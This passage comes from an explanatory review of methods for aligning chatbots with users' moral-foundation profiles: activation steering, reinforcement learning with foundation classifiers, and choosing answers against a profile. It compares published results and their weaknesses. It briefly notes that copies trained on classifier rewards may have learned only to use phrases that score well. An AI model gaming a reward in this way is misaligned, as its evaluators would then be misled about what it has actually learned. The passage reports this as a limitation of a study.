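Steering did little damage to general ability, which the researchers measured with 2,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Across 11 models, accuracy fell by at most 2.25 percentage points at steering strengths up to 0.2, and by up to 5.2 points at 0.4. One of the 11 had scored only 26 per cent before steering, about the same as guessing, so the test could hardly have detected any damage to it. Steering with sparse features lowered another model's accuracy by about 3.5 points. The researchers did not test whether steering made models more biased or toxic, or changed which requests they refused.

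### A vector from two sentences

The Norwegian study used much less text, making each vector from one pair of sentences. For loyalty, one sentence was about being deeply loyal to one's family, group and country, and the other was about betraying them without hesitation. The researchers took the difference between the model's activations for the two sentences at layer 15, multiplied it by 5 and added the result to the model's activations while it answered the questionnaire.

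This flattened the two Qwen3 models' profiles. With the loyalty vector applied, each Qwen3 model's five scores were within 0.13 points of each other. Gemma 4's scores stayed further apart but moved in unexpected ways. The table uses only the normal order of the answer scale, so Gemma 4's starting distance differs from the one above.

| Direction of the push | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Distance from Norwegians |
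|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 | 5.42 |
| Loyalty | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 | 5.67 |
| Betrayal | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 | 1.87 |
| Care and fairness | 28.6 | 32.9 | 30.7 | 30.5 | 31.6 | 8.34 |
| Binding foundations | 17.1 | 22.9 | 22.1 | 21.5 | 23.2 | 8.65 |
| Norwegian average | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 20.0 | 0 |

The vector for care and fairness lowered both of those scores, and the vector for the binding foundations lowered all three binding scores. The betrayal vector brought the model's profile closest to the Norwegian one, mainly by reducing its very high scores for care and fairness. A company that looked only at the distance between the profiles would have chosen that vector.

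Activation steering may still work despite these failures. The researchers used the same layer in every model and chose the strength by testing a model that had failed the attention check, whereas *Tracing Moral Foundations* used hundreds of scenes and picked the best layer for each foundation. But the contrast shows that a vector's effect can't be inferred from its name, so a company would have to test each vector on each model.

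### Training on examples labelled by foundation

Training changes the model itself, so the company doesn't have to add a persona or a vector to every conversation. Dognin, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation*, built an early system of this kind:

1. Train a classifier for each of the five foundations on acts that people have judged, so that it can score any answer from 0 to 1.
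2. Make five copies of a chatbot and train each one by reinforcement learning, with a different classifier's score as the reward.
3. Put the user's question to all five copies.
4. Give the five answers and the user's moral profile to another model, which combines them into one reply.

The aim is to maximize a weighted sum, with the user's profile as the weights:

total = sum of (weight of each foundation × the answer's score on it)

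Suppose the student with the unhappy sister asks for advice. Telling their father scores 0.8 on care and 0.2 on loyalty, and keeping the secret scores 0.4 and 0.9. If she weights care at 0.7 and loyalty at 0.3, telling him scores higher, at 0.62 to 0.55. If her weights are 0.4 and 0.6, keeping the secret scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.44.

The loyalty copy's average score rose from 74 to 98 per cent and the care copy's from 75 to 97 per cent. These scores come from the same classifiers that supplied the rewards during training, so the copies may only have learned to use phrases that score well. Dognin and colleagues judged the combined replies by how many words they shared with reference answers, which is a poor measure of moral content because "tell your father" and "don't tell your father" share nearly all their words.

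In *Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion*, Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu (2026) developed the idea further by training five models on examples that people had labelled with different foundations. They then split the models' answers into short moral claims. Their system ranks pairs of claims by combining scores for the five foundations and turns the top pair into a reply. It scored 0.910 for similarity in meaning to the reference answers, compared with 0.875 for Dognin and colleagues' system.

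However, choosing a pair of claims at random scored 0.883, which also beat the older system. Some of the improvement may therefore come from shorter replies, because the reference answers were usually short. The new system combines the foundations but doesn't use a user's moral profile, so it can't adapt the mixture to the student's family. Neither team asked people to judge the replies.

### Choosing the answer closest to a profile

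A company can also leave the model unchanged and use a profile to choose between possible answers. In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a model score each candidate answer on six foundations, including liberty, after showing it five similar examples. They then used a simple formula to pick the answer whose scores were closest to the target profile. Because the model only scores the answers, its own preferences have less influence on the choice.

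With a 70-billion-parameter model, the method chose the correct answer 58.9 per cent of the time, compared with 54.8 per cent when the researchers described the profile in the prompt. Every question had at least two candidate answers, so guessing would succeed at most about half the time. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the method still reached 58.1 per cent, so the larger model hardly helped.

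Adams and colleagues' labels also make low targets hard to interpret. An answer gets 1 for loyalty if it clearly agrees with a rule about loyalty, 0 if it clearly disagrees, and 0.5 if loyalty isn't relevant. A target near 0 therefore favours disloyal answers. But someone who scores low on loyalty in a questionnaire may not care much about loyalty, and wouldn't necessarily want advice to betray people.

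*Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) reports better results with training, though on tasks that don't involve moral foundations. In one task, a model had to say whether a value such as the right to life supports or opposes an act such as stealing food for orphans. In the other, it had to give the most common answer to a survey question among a group such as American liberals. The best method was reinforcement learning in which the model wrote out its reasoning before answering and was rewarded only if the final answer was correct.

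| Study | Task | Prompting | Best method, same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues | Choose the answer closest to a moral profile | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Say whether a value supports an act | 65.5% | 81.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Give a group's most common survey answer | 53.5% | 72.3% |

The models in the last two rows had only 7 and 8 billion parameters. GPT-4.1, a larger model, reached 76.5 and 66.3 per cent on the same two tasks with prompting alone, so a company with a more capable model may gain less from training. The method also needs a correct answer for every training example. Surveys supply these answers for opinions, but nobody has a list of them for questions like the student's.

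### Whether advice and actions change too

Steering may change a model's questionnaire answers without changing the advice it gives. For example, a steered model might rate loyalty as important but still advise the student to reveal her sister's secret. Neither of the 2026 steering studies tested for this, because both measured the effects of steering with questionnaires.

*Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) found that models prompted to prioritize avoiding harm donated 39 per cent less than models prompted to prioritize loyalty. A prompted profile can therefore affect what a model does as well as what it says. The direction of the effect is surprising, since one might expect models prompted to avoid harm to give more. The value-action study of small models found that a profile didn't reliably make a model's actions match its stated values.

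Better tests would require the model to make decisions. *PersonaManifold* (2026) includes a prompt for writing such questions. In one example, a neighbour's teenage son keeps playing loud music at night, and the options include politely asking him to stop, complaining to the landlord and putting in earplugs. The prompt labels these as care, authority and "loyalty/tolerance". The labels are debatable, because somebody might put in earplugs only to avoid an argument. To avoid this problem, a company could take cases where two foundations clearly conflict, compare the model's advice before and after steering, and have people who hold the target values judge the difference.

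### Effects on the other foundations

The loyalty vector raised Gemma 4's loyalty score by 5.7 points, but also raised authority by 8.4 and purity by 5.9. Some increase in authority and purity would be reasonable, because people who value loyalty tend to value the other binding foundations too. Given the correlations among the Norwegian respondents, someone who scores 5.7 points higher on loyalty would be expected to score about 3.7 points higher on authority, 4.0 on purity and 1.9 on care. Gemma 4's authority score rose by more than twice the expected amount and its care score fell by 7.7, so the steered model's profile doesn't match that of a more loyal Norwegian.

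*Tracing Moral Foundations* reports only the score for the foundation its researchers were trying to change, so its main results can't show whether the other scores changed too. Side effects seem likely, since loyalty and authority had nearly the same direction in all 14 models. A company that wanted its chatbot to respect family loyalty might also make it more deferential to officials, and would notice only if it measured all the foundations each time it adjusted one.

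### Caricature

A model that answers as a member of a group may exaggerate what makes the group different. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) had models answer a questionnaire as members of American political groups, then compared their answers with the groups' real averages. When answering as Republicans, most of the models overstated loyalty and authority, but not care or purity. People also exaggerate when they guess what Republicans think, but less than the models did. Llama3-8b, an exception, tended to understate the binding foundations.

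Training can add to the problem if it rewards a model for giving a group's most common answer. If 55 per cent of a group want more government assistance, the model earns the most reward by always favouring more. That would count as success by Zhang and colleagues' accuracy figures, although it would make a divided group look unanimous.

The modest Norwegian persona worked without obvious caricature, but models may portray other populations less accurately. If a model underestimates the importance of purity, as GPT models did in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, a persona of a typical Moroccan could carry that error into a chatbot's advice. If the student has told the chatbot that her family expects a father's question to be answered honestly, the chatbot should rely on what she said instead of inferring her family's values from their nationality.
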